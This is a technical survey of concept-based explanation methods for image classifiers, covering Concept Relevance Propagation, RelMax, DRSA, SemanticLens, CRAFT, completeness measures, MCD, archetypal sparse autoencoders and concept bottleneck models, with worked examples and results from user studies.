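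### Following one channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) adds a filter to the backward pass. At the chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero before continuing:

Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

Here θ lists the chosen class and channels, and δⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The result is a heat map for that channel on that picture, and the sum of the map is the channel's relevance. In the invented network, the first two rows of the table are the CRP maps for mane and grass. If the user chooses several channels in one layer, relevance can pass through any of them. If the chosen channels are in different layers, relevance has to pass through a chosen channel in each of those layers.

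A channel can contribute more to the score than another channel yet stand out less in the heat map. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that a fur channel contributed more than an eye channel, but the ordinary heat map was brightest at the eye because the eye channel's smaller total was concentrated in far fewer pixels.

CRP gives every channel in the layer a score, so it leaves no residual, unlike Interpretable Basis Decomposition. But these channels can include many that nobody can interpret.

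### Pictures that use a channel

A relevance score doesn't show what a channel detects. The usual way to find out is Activation Maximization, which in its simplest form collects the pictures that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization, or RelMax, which collects the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction.

Activation Maximization and RelMax can choose different pictures because later layers may cancel a strong activation or give it little weight. Suppose the next unit outputs a₁ − a₂, or zero if the difference is negative. A picture with activations (5, 6) activates channel 1 strongly, but the output is zero, so the channel receives no relevance. A picture with activations (3, 1) activates channel 1 less, but the output is 2, so relevance can reach the channel. Activation Maximization would choose the first picture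 for channel 1, and RelMax would choose the second.

One channel in the second-to-last convolutional layer of VGG-16 responds most strongly to brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but is most relevant to the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. Achtibat and colleagues infer that the network uses it mainly for the coarse texture of reptile skin and for grey vehicles. In the top alligator picture, it was the second most relevant channel of its layer, with 5.1% of the relevance, but it ranked 27th, with 0.8%, in the ambulance picture that activated it most.

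Activation-based examples also depend more than RelMax examples on how a channel's response is measured. For another channel, summing the activations over all positions selected pictures of the sea, but taking the highest activation selected the legs of long-haired dogs. RelMax selected sea pictures with both the sum and the maximum.

RelMax is biased towards pictures that the network classifies confidently, because the total relevance equals the class score. It also relies on LRP's rules, so its examples are not independent evidence that the relevance scores are right.

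### One photograph of a tabby cat

Achtibat and colleagues used as an example a photograph of a cat and a dog that a version of VGG-16 classified as "tabby cat". They examined the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels.

1. A backward pass from the "tabby cat" score gave every channel a relevance. Channel 281 ranked first, with 5.8% of the total.
2. A second pass, restricted to channel 281, produced a heat map that covered mainly the cat's head and body.
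3. The RelMax examples for channel 281, masked to show only the relevant parts, had cat-like features in common. The researchers concluded that the channel detects cat heads and fur patterns.
4. They divided the photograph into small regions and marked the two most relevant channels in each. Channel 281 was one of the two in most of the picture.
5. The ordinary heat map also had some relevance at the bottom, where there were flowers. Adding up each channel's map over that region alone put channel 438 first, with 6.1% of the region's relevance, and channel 495 second, with 5.4%. Their examples showed flowerpots and pastures.

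The flowers contributed so little that they would be hard to find from the overall ranking. The analysis shows that the network took some evidence for a cat from vegetation, but not whether it would still have predicted a tabby without the vegetation. The leading channel accounts for only about a seventeenth of the relevance, so "it has a cat's head and fur" is a small part of the explanation and is not guaranteed to be correct.

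### Tests of the relevance scores

To test the ranking, Achtibat and colleagues randomly chose 250 pictures that VGG-16 had classified with a probability above 50%. In the last convolutional layer, they set channels to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant for each picture. Removing 14 of the 512 channels lowered the class's output by 85% on average, and removing 20 lowered it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant channels, the output did not fall by 85% until only about four channels were left.

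This is good evidence that the ranking finds influential channels, but the test tracks only one class's output. Removing channels also changes the other classes' outputs, so the test doesn't show how the class's lead over them changes. A full explanation would also be long, since covering 85% of the relevance in favour of the class took 58 channels and covering 95% took 100.

A channel's high relevance doesn't mean that the prediction depends on it, either. In a photograph of a safe, the heat map highlighted a faint watermark. One of the channels responsible activated most strongly on thin white lines such as spider webs and whiskers, but its RelMax examples mostly showed writing. The same channel was relevant for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, and many ImageNet pictures of these objects had similar watermarks. When the researchers set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark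 to zero, the network's confidence fell, but it still recognised the safe.

The researchers also intervened on a classifier of skin lesions, which seemed to use colourful plasters as evidence. They copied the activations at a plaster's position into 160 pictures without one. The average score for harmless moles rose, in some cases enough to change the prediction. Replacing plasters with plain skin in 25 other pictures had the opposite effect. These edits confirm that the network uses plasters, but they changed every channel at those positions, so they don't isolate the contribution of the "plaster" channel that CRP had found.

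### Could people use the explanations?

For a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks on pictures with a black border. The border appeared on only 30 classes in the first network's training data and on every picture in the second's. Cropping the border out of the test pictures lowered the class score by 31.2% on average in the first network, which had learned to use the border, and by 0.3% in the second.

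The study had 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
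| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Participants who saw CRP explanations did best by a wide margin, though they found their explanations the least clear. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did barely better than guessing.

The comparison was not entirely even, because CRP explanations showed four concepts with example pictures and a suggested name for each, while the other groups saw only heat maps. A program called MILAN wrote the names, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. Some of CRP's advantage may come from these names, especially if any mentioned a border or frame. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

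### When a channel is not a concept

For simplicity, CRP treats each channel as one concept, but Achtibat and colleagues say this assumption will not hold in general. The channel for cars and reptile skin combines at least two concepts. In other cases, several channels each represent part of what a person would call one concept.

For example, four channels in one layer all responded to buttons or keys and had similar activation maps. For a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either, but was highly relevant for typewriters. If all four had the label "buttons", an explanation would list buttons as evidence both for and against the laptop.

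Some explanations are hard to put into words. Four of the five most relevant channels for a koala were located on its face, but the researchers could not tell what they detected there. The fifth seemed to represent a tapered shape with no obvious connection to koalas. For clearer channels, the researchers chose names such as "red spot" based on their own interpretation of the examples. Interpreting the channels of a network trained on birds was difficult because the example birds had many features in common. Adding other ImageNet pictures helped to separate those features.

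CRP can combine channels into a group, but someone still has to choose the group. It can also start from directions other than the channels, if a method can find better ones.

### Choosing directions by relevance

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) replaces channels with subspaces, each consisting of one or more directions in the layer. The method adds a step that rotates the activations into new axes and then back, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Between the two rotations, it can filter relevance through the new axes as CRP filters it through channels.

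Let a be the layer's activations and c a vector whose entries are each active unit's relevance divided by its activation. Then c describes how the output responds to the activations. If the columns of a matrix Uₖ are the directions of subspace k, its relevance is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

For two units with a = (2, 1) and c = (1, −1), the relevances are 2 and −1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, they become 0 and 1. Both pairs add up to 1, so conservation can't be used to choose between the two sets of axes.

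Chormai and colleagues choose the axes in two ways. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance for a class. This subspace is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) uses only a, so it may pick directions in which activations are large but the output hardly responds. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) instead divides the whole layer into several subspaces that each have very high relevance in some pictures, and balances them so that none is neglected.

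DRSA used four subspaces to split the evidence for "basketball" in one picture into maps that highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Nobody specified these concepts in advance, though people had to name them afterwards.

Chormai and colleagues scored the methods by removing square patches from pictures in order of relevance and measuring the area under the curve of the class score as it fell. A smaller area means the explanation ranked important patches higher. For DRSA, they removed patches according to all four maps in parallel. The table gives the results for one VGG-16 with LRP, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes. The two columns come from different tests, so only scores within a column are comparable.

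| How the directions were chosen | One direction kept | Layer divided into four |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, undivided | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| At random | 9.28 | 4.07 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | – |
| Channels grouped by Network Dissection | – | 3.36 |
| From activations alone | 7.92 | 3.20 |
| From activations and relevance (PRCA or DRSA) | **5.36** | **2.81** |

A single PRCA direction did better than the best channel. It beat the other one-direction methods in all six combinations of network and attribution method, and it beat the whole layer in two. Chormai and colleagues suggest that it can beat the whole layer because it leaves out inhibitory signals that hide moderately relevant features. The comparison used the best channel for the class as a whole, whereas CRP can pick different channels for each picture.

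DRSA scored best or tied for best in every combination. On a scene classifier, it scored 2.16, compared with 2.57 for the concept vectors of Interpretable Basis Decomposition, with error bars of up to 0.40. On a newer network, NFNet, it tied with the version that used only activations, so taking relevance into account does not always help.

Even a random division into four parts scored better than the undivided layer, so part of the gain does not come from finding concepts. The test also gives higher scores to maps that highlight different places. This works for separating a ball from a court, but a method that separated a mane's colour from its texture would gain little, because both occupy the same pixels.

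A practical test gives stronger evidence that the subspaces matter. VGG-16 uses watermarks in Chinese characters as evidence for "carton", and one DRSA subspace captured them. Chormai and colleagues added such watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 points without retraining the network. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures raised it by 4.8 points.

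### SemanticLens: searching a network by meaning

Better directions still need to be named. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate the naming with a model such as CLIP. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where they developed the method, offers a live demonstration of the method's search function.

For each unit, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit's meaning. About 30 pictures per unit were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. A user can then type a phrase and find the unit whose vector v best matches the phrase's vector t:

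match = similarity(t, v) − similarity(t₀, v)

Here t₀ is the vector for an empty phrase, which corrects for similarity unrelated to the concept. The method names units by comparing each one with a list of phrases, and leaves a unit unnamed if no phrase matches well enough. For a single prediction, CRP gives each unit's relevance, so the user gets a list of names ranked by relevance. In an audit, users also specify which concepts are valid and which are spurious, and units that match neither count as unexpected. Dreyer and colleagues apply this to melanoma classifiers, comparing what the units represent with the criteria that doctors use.

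This makes it practical to search thousands of units, but it brings back a problem that RelMax was meant to solve. Because SemanticLens selects its pictures by activation, it could label the reptile-skin channel as colourful cars or fruit. Averaging can also blur a unit with several meanings into one vector that represents none of them well. The method includes a score for such units, which users can at least take as a warning not to rely on a single name.

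CRP did not yet work for vision transformers when Dreyer and colleagues released their preprint in January 2025, so they cropped the pictures for those networks using enlarged spatial maps instead. The naming step needs only a set of example pictures for each component, so it also works for directions that come from a sparse autoencoder or from factorising a layer's activations.

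## Concepts discovered by factorising a layer: CRAFT

Labelled pictures limit an explanation to concepts that somebody thought of in advance. The alternative is to look for patterns that recur in a layer's activations and name them afterwards. An early method, ACE, cut the pictures of a class into segments, ran each segment through the network and grouped those with similar activations. Each segment could belong to only one group, so a segment that showed both mane and grass had to be grouped with one or the other. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) instead describes each patch as a mixture of concepts, which it finds by factorising a matrix of activations.

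Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat many discovery methods as versions of one problem. Put the activations in a matrix A, with one row per patch, then look for concept vectors and coefficients whose product is as close to A as possible. The methods differ in what they allow:

- k-means clustering, which ACE uses, describes each patch by exactly one concept.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires concept vectors at right angles to each other and allows negative coefficients.
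- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which CRAFT uses, allows no negative numbers in either the vectors or the coefficients.
- Sparse autoencoders compute the coefficients with a small network and let only a few of them differ from zero.

### Building a concept bank

CRAFT builds a separate set of concepts for each class.

1. Collect pictures that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right. Leaving out its mistakes would hide their causes.
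2. Cut crops from these pictures and enlarge them to the network's input size. ACE had to fill the space around its segments with a plain colour, which can distort the activations.
3. Run each crop up to the chosen layer and average each channel over all positions. With n crops and p channels, this gives an n × p matrix A. No entry is negative if the layer cuts off negative values.
4. Find non-negative matrices U and W that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², the squared reconstruction error. The r columns of W are the concept vectors, which together form the concept bank. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains.
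5. For a new picture, keep W fixed and find the non-negative coefficients that reconstruct its activation best.

According to the appendix of the 2022 preprint of *CRAFT*, r was 25 in all the experiments. People interpret a concept by looking at the crops with the largest coefficients for it. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

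Here is an invented example with three channels, four crops of lion pictures and two concept vectors, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

| Crop | Activation | Coefficient of (2, 1, 0) | Coefficient of (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 3, 4) | 1 | 2 |

For example, crop 4 is 1·(2, 1, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 2) = (2, 3, 4). If crop 1 shows only mane and crop 2 only grass, we can name the vectors "mane" and "grass". The middle channel responds to both concepts, so no single label would suit it, but the factorisation still separates them.

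The solution is not always unique. If we had only crops 3 and 4, the vectors (2, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 4) would also reconstruct them exactly, but each vector would mix mane with grass. Crop 1 rules out this second bank because reconstructing (4, 2, 0) from it requires a negative coefficient. Small crops help rule out such banks because some contain only one concept. Real activations never fit exactly, and finding the best factorisation is computationally hard. CRAFT therefore alternates between improving U and improving W until it reaches a solution, which may be only locally best.

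### How much a concept matters, and where it is

A concept can describe the pictures well without affecting the prediction. To measure its effect, CRAFT multiplies every coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilds the activation and runs it through the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting class score, the total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

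The index for concept i is the variance in the score when only mask i changes, averaged over many settings of the other masks and divided by the score's total variance. It includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others. Fel and colleagues prefer it to TCAV's gradients, which become noisier the further the layer is from the output.

Suppose the lion score is the sum of the first two channels. Then in crop 3, mane contributes 3 to the score and grass contributes 1. The masks all have the same variance, so the indices are 3²/(3² + 1²) = 0.9 for mane and 0.1 for grass, although mane supplies only 75% of the score. Squaring also removes the sign. If the score were channel 1 plus channel 2 minus channel 3, grass would contribute −1, but its index would still be 0.1. A high index therefore shows that a concept strongly affects the score, but not whether it counts for or against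 the class.

The masks act on the reconstruction, which can differ from the original activation. For example, a new picture might have activation (3.5, 1.5, 2.5). The best coefficients are 1.5 for mane and 1 for grass, which give (3, 2.5, 2) and leave a residual of (0.5, −1, 0.5). The network's lion score is 5 for the original activation and 5.5 for the reconstruction, and no Sobol index accounts for the difference of −0.5.

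Fel and colleagues use the indices to rank concepts for a class, and explain single pictures with a heat map for each concept. To make a heat map, one must know how a coefficient changes when a pixel changes, but the coefficients come from an optimisation and have no simple formula. CRAFT therefore differentiates the conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy, which gives the change in the coefficients when the activation changes. Methods such as Grad-CAM can then explain the coefficient for "mane" the same way they explain a class score.

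CRAFT helped explain why a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", which an ordinary heat map did not. The two most influential concepts were dirt, on the ground, and what looked like ski pants, on the astronaut's legs. People in ski pants often appear in pictures of snow shovels. But CRAFT's map shows only where the network detected ski pants, not how much they added to the "shovel" score or whether dirt alone would have been enough to cause the mistake.

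### Which layer to read

Towards the end of a network, pictures of the same class produce increasingly similar activations, so several concepts may merge into one that nobody can interpret. CRAFT splits such concepts recursively. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for the unclear concept, computes their activations in an earlier layer and factorises those to get vectors for its sub-concepts.

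Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. Participants saw five crops and had to find the one from a different concept. With sub-concepts, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 74.8% among the experts, which could be chance, and from 61.1% to 67.0% among the others, which was statistically significant. In a second task, both groups thought a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the parent concept about three quarters of the time.

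The sub-concepts therefore look somewhat more uniform, but this doesn't show that the network builds the parent concept from them. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis point out in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* that CRAFT does not measure how much a sub-concept contributes to its parent. Their method finds concepts in every chosen layer and estimates the strength of the links between them. For "tow truck" in VGG-16, it found colours and edges in the early layers, wheels and asphalt combined into "wheel on the road" in a middle layer, and the truck and its surroundings in the last.

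In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) tested concepts from two layers of a ResNet-50. For each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, they weighted the activations by how much each contributed to the class, extracted six concepts with NMF and found the crop most similar to each concept. They stacked the six crops into a new picture and checked whether the network assigned it to that class.

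| Layer | Crops from any picture | Crops only from pictures assigned to other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| An earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |

The last column is the harder test. In one case, the network had classified the six source pictures as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, but it classified the stacked crops as a basketball. Some of the difference between the layers may be due to crop size, because the crops were 74 pixels wide for the last layer and only 32 for the earlier one. Even so, the last layer is the better place to start explaining a prediction, because little computation separates it from the output. Earlier layers can show what a late concept consists of, but a full explanation that starts at an earlier layer has to account for everything the network does between that layer and the output.

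### Tests of the ranking

Fel and colleagues checked the Sobol ranking by deleting concepts from the reconstruction, most important first, and measuring how fast the class's logit fell. They also added concepts to an empty reconstruction and measured how fast the logit rose. On 100,000 ImageNet pictures, with five random seeds, ordering the concepts by Sobol index changed the logit faster in both tests than ordering them by TCAV score. This was also true for concepts from PCA and two other factorisations.

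The comparison somewhat favours Sobol indices because both the index and the test change the coefficients and measure the effect on the output, whereas TCAV uses only gradients. The test also begins and ends with the reconstruction, so it can't measure how much of the original computation the 25 concepts miss.

In another check, the researchers ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. Its leading concepts for "chain saw" were mostly groups of crops with similar colours, so the recognisable parts in the original explanation depend on what the network learned.

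### What participants learned from CRAFT

Fel and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether the explanations help people. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five pictures, each with the network's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted the network's output on seven new pictures without explanations. The three tasks used a husky-or-wolf classifier with a bias for participants to discover, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and a classifier that confused red foxes with kit foxes. Each CRAFT or ACE group had 22 to 32 people. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three sessions.

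| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT was far ahead on huskies and wolves, where its heat maps added almost ten points. On leaves it was only about one point ahead of SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. On foxes, people who saw CRAFT explanations did worse than those who saw none, and no other method gave a clear improvement.

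One possible reason is that CRAFT extracts the concepts of each class separately, so it may show features that both kinds of fox share. Herdt and Otero Baguer found this problem with two dog breeds. Their six crops for "Alaskan malamute" looked almost the same as those for "Siberian husky", and the network classified the stacked malamute crops as an Eskimo dog, with a probability of only 0.14 for malamute. When they chose concepts that separated malamutes from huskies, the probability for malamute rose to 0.50.

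The study measured whether people could learn a general rule from a few explained examples. This is useful for auditing a network, but a participant could learn the right rule for huskies even if the explanation of a particular husky was wrong.

### Completeness

A concept bank can reconstruct activations closely and still lose the prediction, because later layers may amplify a small error. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much accuracy the concepts preserve:

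completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance)

They compute how similar each part of the input is to each concept vector and set low similarities to zero. They then train a small decoder network to turn these scores back into activations of the original layer, from which the unchanged rest of the network makes the prediction. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) objects that training the decoder can take a long time.

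On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network with 90% accuracy. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the concepts alone give about 88.8%. But both accuracies are measured against the correct labels rather than the network's predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of reviews, so even a completeness of 1 doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce a given prediction.

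Completeness belongs to a set of concepts and can't simply be divided by testing them one at a time. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of its m concepts are present, each with probability one half. Knowing all but one of the concepts is no better than guessing, so completeness is 0, and adding the last raises it to 1. To divide the credit, they use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a concept adds over all the orders in which one could add the concepts:

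sᵢ = Σ |S|!(m − |S| − 1)!/m! · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of concepts that excludes i, and η is completeness. Suppose mane alone has a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.3, and both together 0.7. Mane adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.5. Grass adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.2. The scores add up to 0.7, the completeness of the pair.

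On this measure, ConceptSHAP, the four concepts for the film reviews scored 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. The scores add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, possibly because Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression. The first concept consisted of outright condemnation, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and the second of milder complaints. When the researchers appended five phrases typical of the first concept to every review, the average positive score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score. So a concept that adds more accuracy overall does not necessarily change a single prediction more.

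Yeh and colleagues also trained concept vectors to maximise completeness while keeping each vector close to a coherent group of patches. On artificial pictures where five of 15 shapes determined the labels, participants shown these concepts identified all five shapes. The average was 3.9 with concepts from PCA and 3.0 with concepts from ACE. Only eight people, all graduate students, tested each method.

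### An exact sum, and what it leaves unexplained

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) groups activations that lie close to a common subspace and treats the whole subspace, which may have dozens of directions, as one concept. If MCD is applied to the last hidden layer and only linear steps follow, each picture's logit splits exactly into contributions from each concept and from a remainder, plus a constant, as it does in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Each concept contributes w·aᵢ, where w is the class's weight vector and aᵢ is the concept's part of the activation. The remainder is the part of the activation orthogonal to all the concepts.

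For a photograph of a police van, the concepts appeared to be windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most, and only the remainder counted against the class.

The sum would be just as exact for random subspaces, because the remainder takes up whatever they miss. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also report how much of the class's weight vector the concepts cover, where w⊥ is the part they miss:

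η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|²

In the invented example, w is (1, 1, 0) and the part of w that the mane and grass concepts don't capture is (−1/6, 1/3, −1/6), so η = 1 − (1/6)/2 = 0.92. Yet the two concepts reproduce the scores of all four crops exactly, because no crop has any activation in the missing direction. So η describes the weights, and an η of 0.5, the value in most of the MCD experiments, doesn't mean that the concepts preserve half of the predictions.

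Completeness also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. If we replace the mane and grass vectors with their sum, (2, 2, 2), and their difference, (2, 0, −2), the new vectors are at right angles, as PCA requires. They span the same plane, so η is still 0.92 and every crop is still an exact combination of the two. But crop 2, which shows only grass, is now half the sum minus half the difference, so describing it takes both vectors, neither of which represents grass.

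Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a form of completeness under very strict assumptions, but warn that its directions are not trained to be meaningful to people. Vielhaben and colleagues needed 147 PCA directions on average to reach an η of 0.5 for a class in a ResNet-50. With MCD they needed only 4.8 concepts, but these had 44 dimensions each, or roughly 210 directions in all. A reader still has to work out what each 44-dimensional concept represents. Vielhaben and colleagues accept that this may confuse non-experts, because they put faithfulness to the network ahead of familiar concepts.

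The number of concepts needed also depends on how the network was trained. For "beach wagon", five MCD concepts gave an η of 0.89 in one ResNet-50 but only 0.49 in another trained with a newer procedure.

### Running the procedure again

If a second run finds different concepts, two people could get different explanations of the same prediction from the same network. The CRAFT preprint acknowledges that NMF may have several solutions but reports low variance between runs. Its evidence is that the deletion and insertion curves hardly changed across five seeds. Two concept banks can produce similar curves even if their concepts differ, so this is only weak evidence that the concepts were stable.

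Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared the concept vectors directly. They ran each method four times on DINOv2, a large vision model, changing only the random seed. They then paired the vectors from two runs to maximise the average cosine similarity, where 1 means the two sets are identical.

| Method | Similarity between runs | Share of variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (TopK) | 0.54 | 89.5% |
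| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex-NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

With an ordinary autoencoder, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match had a similarity of 0.58. The two NMF variants were much more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Unlike CRAFT's NMF, they accept negative activations, so their results don't directly apply to CRAFT. The archetypal autoencoder, which keeps every concept vector close to a weighted average of real activations, seemed to be both stable and good at reconstruction.

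Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced that stability to the starting point. All archetypal runs began with the same concept vectors, while the ordinary autoencoders began with random ones. On DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, the distance between two ordinary runs was 0.433 from random starts and 0.068 from a shared start. Adding the archetypal constraint to the shared start raised the distance to 0.243, so the constraint made the runs less alike. In a small language model, archetypal runs with different starting vectors became more similar during training, but only about half as fast as ordinary ones. The tests covered one class of pictures and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings, but they are enough to undermine the original explanation for the stability.

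Brzozowski and Chung also found that the similarity measure is misleading when all activations share a large average component, because any two concept vectors then point in roughly the same direction. Cluster centres from DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.30 to each other, and subtracting the mean reduced this to zero. *Archetypal SAE* describes a step that would have removed this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code. In the invented example, the banks for crops 3 and 4 have a similarity of 0.84, even though one separates mane from grass and the other contains only mixtures.

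## Forcing the prediction through named concepts: concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each named concept and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Its accuracy is therefore a direct test of whether the concepts are sufficient for the prediction, whereas completeness estimates how much accuracy a network could keep if it had to rely on them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and tested the design on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

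### From picture to concepts to class

Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, then train each unit to match people's labels for that concept. If g turns a picture x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a class, the prediction is f(g(x)). They compare three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the class from the true concept labels. Only at test time does f receive the scores from g.
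- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error.

With a very large λ, joint training amounts to sequential training. As λ approaches zero, it produces an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have as many units as there are concepts.

The knee task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points and ten features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bird task uses CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee errors below are root mean square errors.

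| Training | Knee grade error | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so its attribute error comes from linear classifiers trained afterwards on its activations, as in TCAV.

In knee grading, the bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. Radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define it. The bird attributes do not define a species in this way, and the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

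In the bird models f is linear, so each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions plus a constant, with no residual, unlike in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. But the sum explains only the second half of the model. The first half, g, is still a deep network, and you can't tell from a high score for "black wings" what in the picture produced it.

### Correcting a concept score

If a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is an X-ray artefact, they can overwrite its score, and f then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the true concept labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became substantially more accurate, but only after several groups of related attributes were corrected.

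The independent model had slightly higher error than the other two with no knee concepts corrected, but the lowest error with all ten corrected. Its f was trained on true concept values, which corrections supply, while the f in each of the other two was trained on the imperfect scores of g. In a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. So a person can always overwrite a score, but f may not use the new value as the person intends.

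The scores in the sequential and joint bird models are logits, which have no fixed value for "true". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues set its score to the 95th percentile of the training scores if it was true and to the 5th if it was false. A variant of the joint model that used probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its species error rate was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. The bird test also favored the method, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and all birds of a species had the same attributes.

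Correcting a concept's score can also show what a prediction depended on. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin lesion that its model, M-CBM, misdiagnosed as basal cell carcinoma because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting this score to zero gave the correct diagnosis. If zero is within the allowed range, this one concept is a contrastive set, so every sufficient reason for the misdiagnosis must include it.

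Users can also correct a whole class of mistakes by removing concepts. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained a bottleneck on pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. The test pictures also showed landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for landbirds on water from 71.3% to 86.6%.

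### Doing without concept labels

Labelling thousands of pictures for a hundred concepts is expensive, so later designs obtain the concepts in other ways. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou's post-hoc concept bottleneck models turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model, using concept vectors like those of TCAV or text concepts from CLIP. If the concepts aren't enough, a residual path can pass further information directly to the classifier. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a path interferes with corrections, because it may carry information about the concept a person is correcting.

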